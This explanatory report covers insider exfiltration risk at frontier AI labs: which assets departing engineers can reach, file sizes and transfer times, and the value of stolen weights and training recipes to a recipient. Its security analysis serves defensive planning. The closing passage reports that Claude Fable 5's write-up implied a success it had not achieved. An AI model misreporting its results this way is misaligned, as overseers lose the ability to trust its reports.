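# Model weights, code, designs and training recipes: what departing engineers can take from AI labs, and what to protect first

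## What an AI lab holds and what a departing engineer can reach

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their confidential property includes the trained models, the code and data that produced them, the designs of the computers that run them, and what their engineers have learned from doing the work. A departing engineer, meaning a technical employee who has left or is about to leave for a rival, a start-up or a foreign employer, may take some of this property. Labs try to prevent this with insider controls, which include limits on who can open which files, software that blocks copying, and checks when someone resigns.

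Such controls cost money and frustrate staff, who must ask for access and wait for it. No lab can apply the strictest version to everything it owns, so each has to decide what to protect first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes what protection of different strengths would require. It leaves each organisation to decide what to protect by weighing an asset's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it.

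### From raw data to a running model

Closed labs do not publish lists of their secrets, but some open projects publish nearly everything they make. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this for its Olmo models, and two Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre CSCS do it for their Apertus models. These releases give a fair idea of what a commercial lab holds, though a commercial lab works at a larger scale and may also own designs for its own chips.

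*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one model from start to finish. Its raw data included web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other material in roughly the form in which the team collected it. Even after cleaning, the pool for the first stage of training came to 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The data pipeline is the code and rules that collect, filter and mix the data. For Olmo 3, it turned PDFs into plain text, removed duplicates across trillions of tokens and selected which documents to repeat. The final mix drawn from the pool was about 6 trillion tokens. Two labs with the same pool but different pipelines could train on quite different text.

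Pretraining follows, the long phase in which the model learns to predict the next token. Training code runs this phase and spreads the computation over hundreds or thousands of processors. The training recipe is the set of choices that produce the model: its architecture, data mixture, schedules, settings and post-training steps. The recipe overlaps slightly with the pipeline, since it includes the proportions of the data mixture, which the pipeline's code implements.

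A training run also produces experiment logs and checkpoints. The logs record what the team tried, the settings they used and the results. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, saved partway through so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work and researchers can compare stages. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The release list in *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the OLMo project's first models, includes more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and the complete training metrics.

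Post-training shapes the model for use. The Olmo team trained its model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It ran each stage several times with different settings. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) published a separate set of weights for each post-training stage, so their two finished models come with seven earlier versions, not counting the checkpoints within each stage. A closed lab presumably also has the versions that did not work out.

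The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues add that most of this time went to applying their best recipe. The research that found the recipe took additional time, and what remains of it is in logs, documents and the memories of the people who did it.

Infrastructure designs are the documents and code that describe the chips, networks and cluster software on which models train and run. Unlike a checkpoint, they usually support many models in succession. At deployment the lab adds the final weights, which are the version it offers to users, and serving code, which loads those weights onto machines and turns requests into answers. Much of the skill in writing serving code is in making it run cheaply, for instance by storing the weights at lower numerical precision.

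### Need and reach

Xu and colleagues list the contributors to Apertus, an open project, by area of work, which shows roughly who handles what. Nine people appear under data and compliance, seven under pretraining, fifteen under supervised finetuning (the training on worked examples) and fifteen under infrastructure. The infrastructure staff all come from the supercomputing centre, and none of them appears under data or training. Other areas overlap more. Four of the five people under reinforcement learning also worked on supervised finetuning, and one person appears under alignment, inference and evaluation. An open project has no reason to keep its teams apart, but people in a closed lab who build successive stages of one model would have similar reasons to see each other's work.

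The table applies that division of labour to a commercial lab. It shows ordinary need; actual permissions differ from one company to another.

| Asset | Staff who normally need it |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Data-collection and compliance staff |
| Data pipeline | Data engineers, and the pretraining researchers who choose the mix |
| Training code | Pretraining and post-training researchers, and the engineers who keep runs going |
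| Training recipe | The researchers who design the runs; most others need only a part of it |
| Experiment logs | Researchers in training and evaluation |
| Infrastructure designs | Chip, network and cluster engineers |
| Checkpoints | Post-training, evaluation and interpretability researchers |
| Final weights | The engineers who deploy the model; most other staff only need to send it requests |
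| Serving code | Inference and product engineers |

Engineers can often reach more than this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented company, where a data researcher, Dr. Chen, needs to know how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on the data so she can decide which data to gather next. A short summary would answer her question, but the colleague she asks pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. In a second version of the story, the company has encrypted messaging, managed accounts and central storage, but Dr. Chen can still open the full recipe because any logged-in employee can.

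Outsiders would find it hard to establish how many real labs resemble the invented one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, warns that a company may defend its public product well while leaving training infrastructure, weight storage, experiment tracking or internal code repositories comparatively exposed. A departing engineer uses those systems every day.

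### Code, documents and memory

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insight" for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It covers methods for training, post-training and running the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets and model weights from the term, but note that someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Most of the other assets in the table contain algorithmic insights, and the training recipe consists almost entirely of them.

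A single recipe can exist as code in a repository, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it. A thief can copy the code, take the document or ask someone who knows the recipe. The written forms also multiply, and locking the main repository does not protect copies kept elsewhere. The RAND study mentions local notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code branches and drafts of conference talks as places where insights collect.

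Tacit knowledge is what an engineer knows from experience and carries away without copying anything. An engineer might remember, for example, that a certain setting made large runs unstable, or that a promising idea wasted two months. Some of this can be written down, as Xu and colleagues did in a retrospective on their pretraining run and a section on engineering problems and their solutions, but much of it never is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise that what they remember is proprietary, so even an honest leaver could leak it.

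Exfiltration means moving protected information out of an organisation without permission to transfer it. An engineer who is allowed to read a file therefore still exfiltrates it by sending it to a new employer without that permission. The term fits copied files well but fits memory badly, because departing engineers cannot leave their tacit knowledge behind.

In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, lists proprietary code, model architectures, training data, optimization methods and deployment strategies among AI companies' trade secrets. Most of what a lab holds could therefore qualify, but this depends partly on how the lab protects it. A training recipe that anyone in the company can open is less likely to qualify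 than one shared only with a few named people.

### The departing engineer and other threats

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US research programme on tampered AI models, contrasts outside hackers, who have to get in first, with insiders, who start with legitimate credentials and know the systems. RAND puts insiders in the same class of threat as a criminal group of about ten professionals working for months with up to $1 million, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defensive measures overlap only in part. A departing engineer may also have written the files that matter, which a hacker would have to find among thousands.

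Departing engineers who take material usually do so to help their careers, because it would save time at a new employer or start-up working on similar problems. Some may regard what they take as their own work. They tend to have only a short time to copy it, between deciding to leave and their last day, and the lab often learns of the decision only when they give notice. *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (Reuters, 2026) reports an allegation of this type, involving files about a product.

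A planted spy joins the company to collect information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who train their own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds remote job applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images. A spy can wait for years, move towards the right team and take a little at a time, so a check at resignation comes too late. Other spies are ordinary employees whom someone recruits or pays after they join. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors accuse a former product engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that they cited the engineer's ties to Saudi Arabia in arguing for detention. File controls would not have prevented the alleged recording, because it targeted conversations.

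A whistleblower may have the same access as any of these insiders but wants to report conduct they believe is dangerous or unlawful, whether to a regulator, a journalist or the public. Evidence of what the company knew and decided, such as test results and internal messages, is useful for this, while a training recipe rarely is. Software that detects copying cannot easily be used to distinguish a whistleblower from a thief, so a lab that tightens its controls also has to decide how staff can raise concerns.

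People move between these groups. If a foreign company recruits an engineer before they give notice, the engineer has only until their departure to take material, like any other leaver, but also has a future employer who may want it, much as a spy's client would.

### Recorded thefts and the focus on weights

Much of the writing on AI security concerns the final weights. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), calls them an AI organisation's "crown jewels" because they combine the results of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in late 2023, when the company had about 300 employees, that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer that bases its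 planned security measures on RAND's study, though those measures also cover training environments and code.

Recorded insider cases have involved code and documents. The TrojAI report lists engineers accused of taking Tesla's driver-assistance code, an engineer accused of taking source code from Yahoo, and a Google engineer later convicted over documents on chips and training software. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts at least two frontier AI companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, as VentureBeat recounts.

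The mismatch has several possible explanations, which call for different priorities. Engineers may not have taken weights because the files are large and well guarded, in which case labs should keep guarding them. Departing engineers may also have had little use for weights, since a new employer with its own models gains more from a method than from a rival's weights. Or the public cases may be a poor sample, because companies miss some thefts and don't report others, and because several of the best-known cases come from firms or teams that had no frontier model to steal.

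## How easily each asset can be carried out

In the recorded cases, insiders took code and documents, not weights. One common explanation is that weights are too large to take and stored too centrally to reach. Simple arithmetic can test whether they are too large. Their location is harder to check because closed labs do not say how many copies of their models exist, but cloud companies and customers have published enough to show where some of them are.

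### File sizes and transfer times

Engineers call each number in a model's weights a parameter. The size of the file follows from a short formula:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Labs often store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes) and can round it to 8 or 4 bits to make the model cheaper to run. This rounding, called quantization, usually loses some accuracy. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB, or trillion bytes) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Closed labs seldom disclose parameter counts, but one trillion is realistic, since several open models have that many or more.

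The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home or small office, a 1 TB file (8 trillion bits) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other assets, assuming 40 bytes per line of code, 2,500 per page of text and 4 per token.

| Asset | Approximate size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
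|---|---|---|
| Raw data, 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 TB | 56 days |
| Weights, one trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours |
| The same weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 11 hours |
| Weights of a small model, 7 billion parameters at 16 bits | 14 gigabytes (GB) | 19 minutes |
| Codebase, one million lines | 40 megabytes (MB) | 3 seconds |
| Data pipeline, 50,000 lines | 2 MB | 0.2 seconds |
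| Training recipe, 20 pages | 50 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds |

The formula agrees with the published sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per parameter. At exactly 4 bits, the file would be 1.4 TB. The other 0.16 TB probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision and from extra numbers needed to decode the rounded parameters.

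Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next version, also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese news site IT Home, gave its size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which matches the formula. Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters, is about 2 TB at 16 bits and 520 GB at 4 bits, according to Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide for hobbyists.

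The same model can be stored in files of very different sizes. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses Kimi K3 to roughly 2.5 bits per parameter, which would reduce it to about 0.9 TB. A checkpoint saved mid-training can be several times larger than the finished weights, because it also stores the additional values for each parameter that are needed to restart the run.

Raw data is usually larger still. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 TB, thirty times the size of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and the images probably took up more space than the same number of text tokens would. By the same estimate for text, the pool of 9 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 takes up about 36 TB.

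The data pipeline is tiny by comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, and a 50,000-line pipeline would be 30 million times smaller than 60 TB of text. An engineer who copied only the pipeline would still have most of the decisions about which text to use.

### Size as a barrier

The 22-hour transfer time depends on the connection speed. A 10-gigabit link, which is common inside data centres, could carry 1 TB in about 13 minutes. The same file fits on a pocket drive, and some hold several times as much.

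The weights of OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, were small enough to carry by hand. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. Keating (2026) reported the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and van der Weij reproduced the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

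People who work with open models also routinely transfer files of this size. *Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's list of its trillion-parameter models on the sharing site Hugging Face, showed about 220,000 downloads for one model. Some were probably partial or automated, but even if only a small fraction were complete, that would be thousands of full copies.

Size does rule out some ways of taking weights. A 20-page recipe has perhaps 8,000 or 9,000 words, so someone could read it aloud in about an hour. At the same pace, reading out 1 TB of weights would take about two thousand years. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, describe them in a job interview or photograph them from a colleague's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat surveillance of conversations and screens as a much more serious threat to algorithmic insights than to weights. A spy who wants the weights might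 watch a screen to learn a password, but would still have to copy the file.

A terabyte leaving the company is also easy to notice, because an engineer's ordinary email, documents and code changes do not add up to that much. The transfer may take long enough for a security team to stop it partway, and an incomplete copy of the weights is usually of little use because a model needs nearly all of its parameters to work. A codebase that takes three seconds to send leaves no time to respond, and even a fragment of it may contain the method the recipient wanted.

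A security team can notice the transfer only if it watches the route by which the file leaves. Files of this size move within a lab's own systems all the time, as training runs save checkpoints and engineers load finished models onto serving machines. A transfer is unusual only when the file goes somewhere it does not belong, such as a laptop or an outside network. Size becomes a firm barrier only if the lab also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) recommends such limits for defence against the most capable attackers.

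So the safety of the weights depends on where the lab keeps them, who can read them there and whether anyone monitors that access, and it can't be inferred from their size.

### How many copies exist

Weights are easier to centralize than know-how because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a lab can confine them to secured servers. This does not establish that labs have done so.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues urged frontier labs to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to let fewer people access the weights. They listed both measures among the urgent priorities that labs had not yet fully implemented. Labs may have made considerable progress since then, but outsiders have little way to check.

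Even a careful lab needs more than one copy of a model's weights. The 2024 study covers five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an application programming interface (API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests), and deployment on a customer's premises. A popular model may be in all five at once.

Public deployment probably accounts for most copies of a model's weights. A model can answer requests only if one machine, or a group working together, has loaded its weights into memory. Dell's customer page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one Dell server model with Nvidia processors as a compatible platform. A service with millions of users needs many such machines, all with access to the weights. Most staff never touch these copies, but the engineers who maintain the serving system may be able to.

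Cloud partners hold copies too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. An answer in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes AWS documentation saying that each model provider uploads its models to an escrow account, and that a separate Bedrock account has permission to call them. The quoted passage describes limits on what model providers can see of customers' data, not who at AWS can reach the weights.

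AWS also serves some models from several regions. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a request for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku that starts in Ohio may go to any of three US regions. Each region must be able to load the weights, so the number of usable copies grows with the number of regions.

The briefcases carried to Los Alamos put a copy of o3's weights on a customer's premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 after a move to a classified network. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring presumably does not extend to that network, so the company has to rely on the laboratory's security to protect that copy.

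Research copies of the weights are probably the most relevant to a departing engineer, because many researchers need direct access to the weights and can't do their work by querying the finished model. The lab can watch the files closely if these researchers all work on one controlled cluster, but each separate storage system is another place to secure.

What an engineer could take depends on how many readable copies their own account can reach, so the total number of copies is a poor measure. An OpenAI engineer does not gain access to a classified government computer just because it runs an OpenAI model, and someone who maintains a cloud partner's servers may have no access to the developer's research systems. The lab also has to check how many readable copies its partners' employees can reach, and it will not hear when those employees resign.

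Smaller models are even easier to carry out. Labs release compact versions that are cheaper to run, and they train models for narrow tasks such as handling speech or scoring another model's answers. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes Kimi-Audio-7B alongside its trillion-parameter models. The "7B" indicates 7 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up 14 GB. That would fit easily on a phone and take about 19 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Smaller models are usually less capable overall, but one that does a specialised job unusually well may be a valuable secret, and a lab may guard it less closely than its largest model.

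Some post-training methods specialise a model by storing a set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. This set may be a small fraction of the size of the full model, but it is normally of little use without the original weights.

### Four security characteristics

File size is only part of what makes an asset easy to carry out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four characteristics to describe how hard an algorithmic insight is to secure:

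- Complexity and size: how much information the insight contains and how intricate it is.
- Access: who inside the organisation needs it for their work.
- Medium and location: whether it exists in documents, code, hardware, people's minds or several of these.
- Observability: whether outsiders can detect or infer it, for example from the behaviour of a finished model.

The characteristics apply equally to other assets, including weights. The table uses them to compare four assets at a typical lab. The details will vary between labs, especially for chip designs, since many labs buy their chips from other companies.

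| Asset | Complexity and size | Access | Medium and location | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 to 2 TB for one trillion parameters; impossible to memorise | Deployment engineers and some researchers | Files and memory on servers, some of them at partners | Outsiders can test the model's behaviour but cannot read its parameters |
| Codebase | About 40 MB for a million lines; hard to memorise as a whole, though key parts may be short | Researchers and engineers on many teams | Repositories, with working copies on staff computers | Mostly hidden; speed and outputs give some clues |
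| Training recipe | About 50 kilobytes; an expert could explain the main points in conversation | The researchers who design the runs, and often others | Code, documents, messages and memory | Outputs and benchmark results reveal parts; many choices leave no visible trace |
| Chip design | Specifications of perhaps a few hundred pages; layout files of many gigabytes | Chip engineers, and suppliers who help make the chip | Design systems, documents, memory and the chip itself | Someone with a finished chip can study it, but not the reasons for each choice |

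Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that small, simple insights are harder to secure because one person could memorise or copy them, while large or complex ones are inherently harder to steal. This is convincing for insights carried out in memory or conversation, but less so for files. Their example of a large and complex insight is a pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, yet 50,000 lines take up only 2 MB. An engineer could copy that almost instantly, though not recite it. Complexity may still slow down the recipient, who has to understand the code and adapt it to different systems.

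Code is easier to carry out than weights because it is smaller and more people have access to it. Many engineers need to read and change the codebase, often with a working copy on their own machine. Fewer staff need the weights, so a lab can restrict access to them more tightly. A lab that lets hundreds of researchers download the weights loses much of this advantage and has to rely on someone noticing a very large transfer.

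A rival has less need of an insider for ideas it can observe in a public model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce. But a subtle training trick may leave no obvious sign in the finished model. Once a model is public, a lab therefore gains less from hiding the ideas its behaviour reveals. The settings, failed attempts and engineering details behind those ideas may still be secret, and a departing engineer is one of the few people who could supply them.

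The four characteristics do not measure value, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its central idea is compact, so it lacks the natural defence of large files, which a lab can watch for. Participants in their workshop thought an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

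Some parts of a single asset can also be much easier to carry out than others. A chip's full layout may be a very large set of files, useful mainly to people with specialised software and a manufacturer. But the specification that explains how the chip works could fit in an ordinary document, and the chip's designers may remember the most important choices. A lab that rates the whole design as hard to carry out because the layout is large would miss the parts that an engineer could most easily take.

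## What each asset is worth to whoever receives it

A departing engineer can take a training recipe far more easily than a set of weights, but a lab also has to consider what the recipient could do with either. A file that puts one company months ahead may be useless to another that lacks the computers to use it.

### Immediate and generative value

Stolen weights are useful at once. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, whoever has them can run the model, adjust it with further training and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen algorithmic insight can't be run, but it can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards. The RAND team considers some insights more valuable than any single model because of this "generative advantage".

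One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Anyone who obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

An insight is most useful to a recipient with the compute, data and skilled engineers to apply it. A recipient without them can still sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to fix a particular weakness.

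Someone who stole a training recipe would still have to pay for the final training run but could skip much of the research before it. Spending by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives an idea of how much that could save. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. These figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware serves many projects, but they suggest that the final run was a small part of the cost.

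RAND's contrast has exceptions. Some insights take few resources to use, because post-training and inference methods can improve a model that anyone can download. Weights can also have generative value if the model is good at AI research, because a thief could use it to speed up their own research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the report that Anthropic's progress was already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI now does part of the research.

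### How long stolen weights stay ahead

The advantage of stolen weights is whatever they can do that the best free open-weight model can't. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a closed model on public sale first matched its score on an index of AI progress.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Most of the earlier releases that Raschka lists were two to six months behind.

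Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of about four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure may be a better guide to performance in real work.

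By these measures, a thief with the weights of the best released model would be two to ten months ahead of what others can download. The weights of an unreleased model would give a longer lead. Raschka cautions that labs may reach a given score privately well before they sell a model that reaches it, and a departing engineer may have access to those unreleased models.

A stolen copy also falls behind the lab's newer models. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5 had scored 323 by early June 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 337 by the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on December 3. A copy of Fable 5 taken in June would have been two versions behind within six months. It would still work as well as it did on the day of the theft, so a thief who needed only Fable 5's level of ability would lose nothing.

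The thief also misses improvements that depend on running a service. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. The stolen weights contain only what the model had learned when they were copied, and the thief doesn't have the lab's users, whose feedback could improve it further.

### Valuing a recipe in months

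A recipe is harder to value because it has no score of its own. One way to estimate its value is by how long the recipient would otherwise have waited for an equal improvement. Researchers often express such improvements as effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. A method that halves the compute needed for a result counts as doubling effective compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that historical rate, a simple formula converts a stolen method into time:

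months gained = 8 × log2(efficiency gain)

The efficiency gain is the compute that the recipient's current method needs divided by the compute that the stolen method needs for the same result. A stolen method that needs 30% less compute gives a gain of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The base-2 logarithm of the gain is the number of doublings of effective compute, here 0.51. At eight months per doubling, the method is worth about four months.

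The formula does not count the money a recipient saves. With this method, a lab that spends $500 million on a training run would save $150 million and a start-up that spends $1 million would save $300,000, yet both gain four months. The recipient also saves money on each new run until it has a better method.

Adding up the months for several stolen methods would overstate their value, because improvements overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small models, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. By the formula, the time gained is then about two years instead of three.

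The figure of eight months is itself uncertain, and it describes a period that ended in 2023. Several later studies estimate the yearly gain from better methods:

- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied what it cost to run models at a given level of performance between April 2024 and November 2025. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, they attributed a gain of about 3 times a year to better methods.
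- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstructed the gains of 2012 to 2023 from experiments with individual methods and arrived at about 2.1 times a year.
- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They measured a gain of 1.57 times a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed earlier estimates and gave a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

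The table applies each estimate to the method that saves 30%. It replaces the eight months in the formula with the doubling time that each yearly gain implies.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time per doubling | Value of a 30% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small-scale pretraining | 1.57 times | 18 months | 9.5 months |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, reconstruction of 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 11 months | 5.8 months |
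| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 4.1 months |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, cost of running models | 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.9 months |

The same method is worth fewer months of progress when the field moves faster, because others will reach the same point sooner. It would be worth about six months at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and about one month at the fast end.

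These studies do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on these estimates, warns against being reassured that Ho's figure agrees with the 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress*. Ho's figure is for training, while the other is for running finished models, where the essay attributes most of the gains to small models that learned from larger ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. For a 30% saving, the evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than "a few months".

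A rival whose compute is growing could reach the same point sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. With a threefold annual gain from better methods, effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year, and a rival at that pace would close a 1.43-fold gap in less than two months.

### Gains that appear only at scale

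A method's gain can depend on how much compute the recipient has, but the formula uses a single number for it. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the known improvements on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other studies' estimates for methods they had not tested.

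They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI's review, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. By the formula, the transformer would be worth 21 months to the smaller developer and 38 months to the larger one.

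The results, extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, suggest that most of the progress since 2012 came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Most of the other changes gave less than a twofold gain each at any scale. As Epoch AI notes, this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about a hundred-thousandth of that 2023 level.

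If the pattern holds, a small company that stole some of a frontier lab's best methods would get much less from them than the lab does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. Patel and Han also suggest that many model improvements mattered mainly because they kept very large runs from failing, a problem that a company training on a few dozen processors does not have.

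In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and separated the effect of training compute from that of the developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, which suggests that private know-how matters more at small scale.

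The results probably differ because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues mostly tested architectures and training settings, while Mertens and colleagues included everything particular to a developer, such as fine-tuning, better data and using a stronger model as a teacher. Microsoft, which is known for small models trained on carefully made synthetic data, had one of the highest estimates, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. A start-up would therefore have little use for a method that stabilises a training run on 100,000 processors, but could gain a lot from a lab's method of making training data for small models.

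### Transferability

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use transferability to mean how easily an insight works with other models, hardware and tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some innovations suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and supporting software. For example, a company that rents standard processors could copy few details of a design made for one lab's own chips and network.

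Data pipelines appear to transfer well. Patel and Han trained models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven training datasets, and found that the benefits of better data and better recipes were mostly independent. A thief could therefore combine a stolen pipeline with their own architecture and still expect most of the gain. At the largest scale they tested, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12 since 2019, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes.

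This makes the pipeline look like one of the most valuable assets for its size, but the evidence comes from small models and public data. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from a wider range of text. Their results also aren't enough to tell how much better a frontier lab's private pipeline is than the best public one, and only that difference would be worth stealing.

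Post-training methods can also be useful to a recipient, who can apply them to an open-weight model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove its gains for 18 months. Much of that gain came from using more compute for reinforcement learning, so the recipe alone would not have been enough. But a recipient with moderate resources could skip pretraining and put all of them into post-training, where the stolen recipe would help.

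### How soon others find the method

A method loses its value when something better replaces it or others work it out for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time until either happens an insight's shelf life, and say it can range from weeks to years. Raschka's dates suggest how quickly an idea can spread once a public model demonstrates it. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile, and when DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, was released, it was only 130 days behind the closed frontier.

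AI agents could shorten this time further if they can rediscover methods unaided. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new post-training method. They compared the results with a recently published method, unseen by either model, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful, although its write-up implied that it had.

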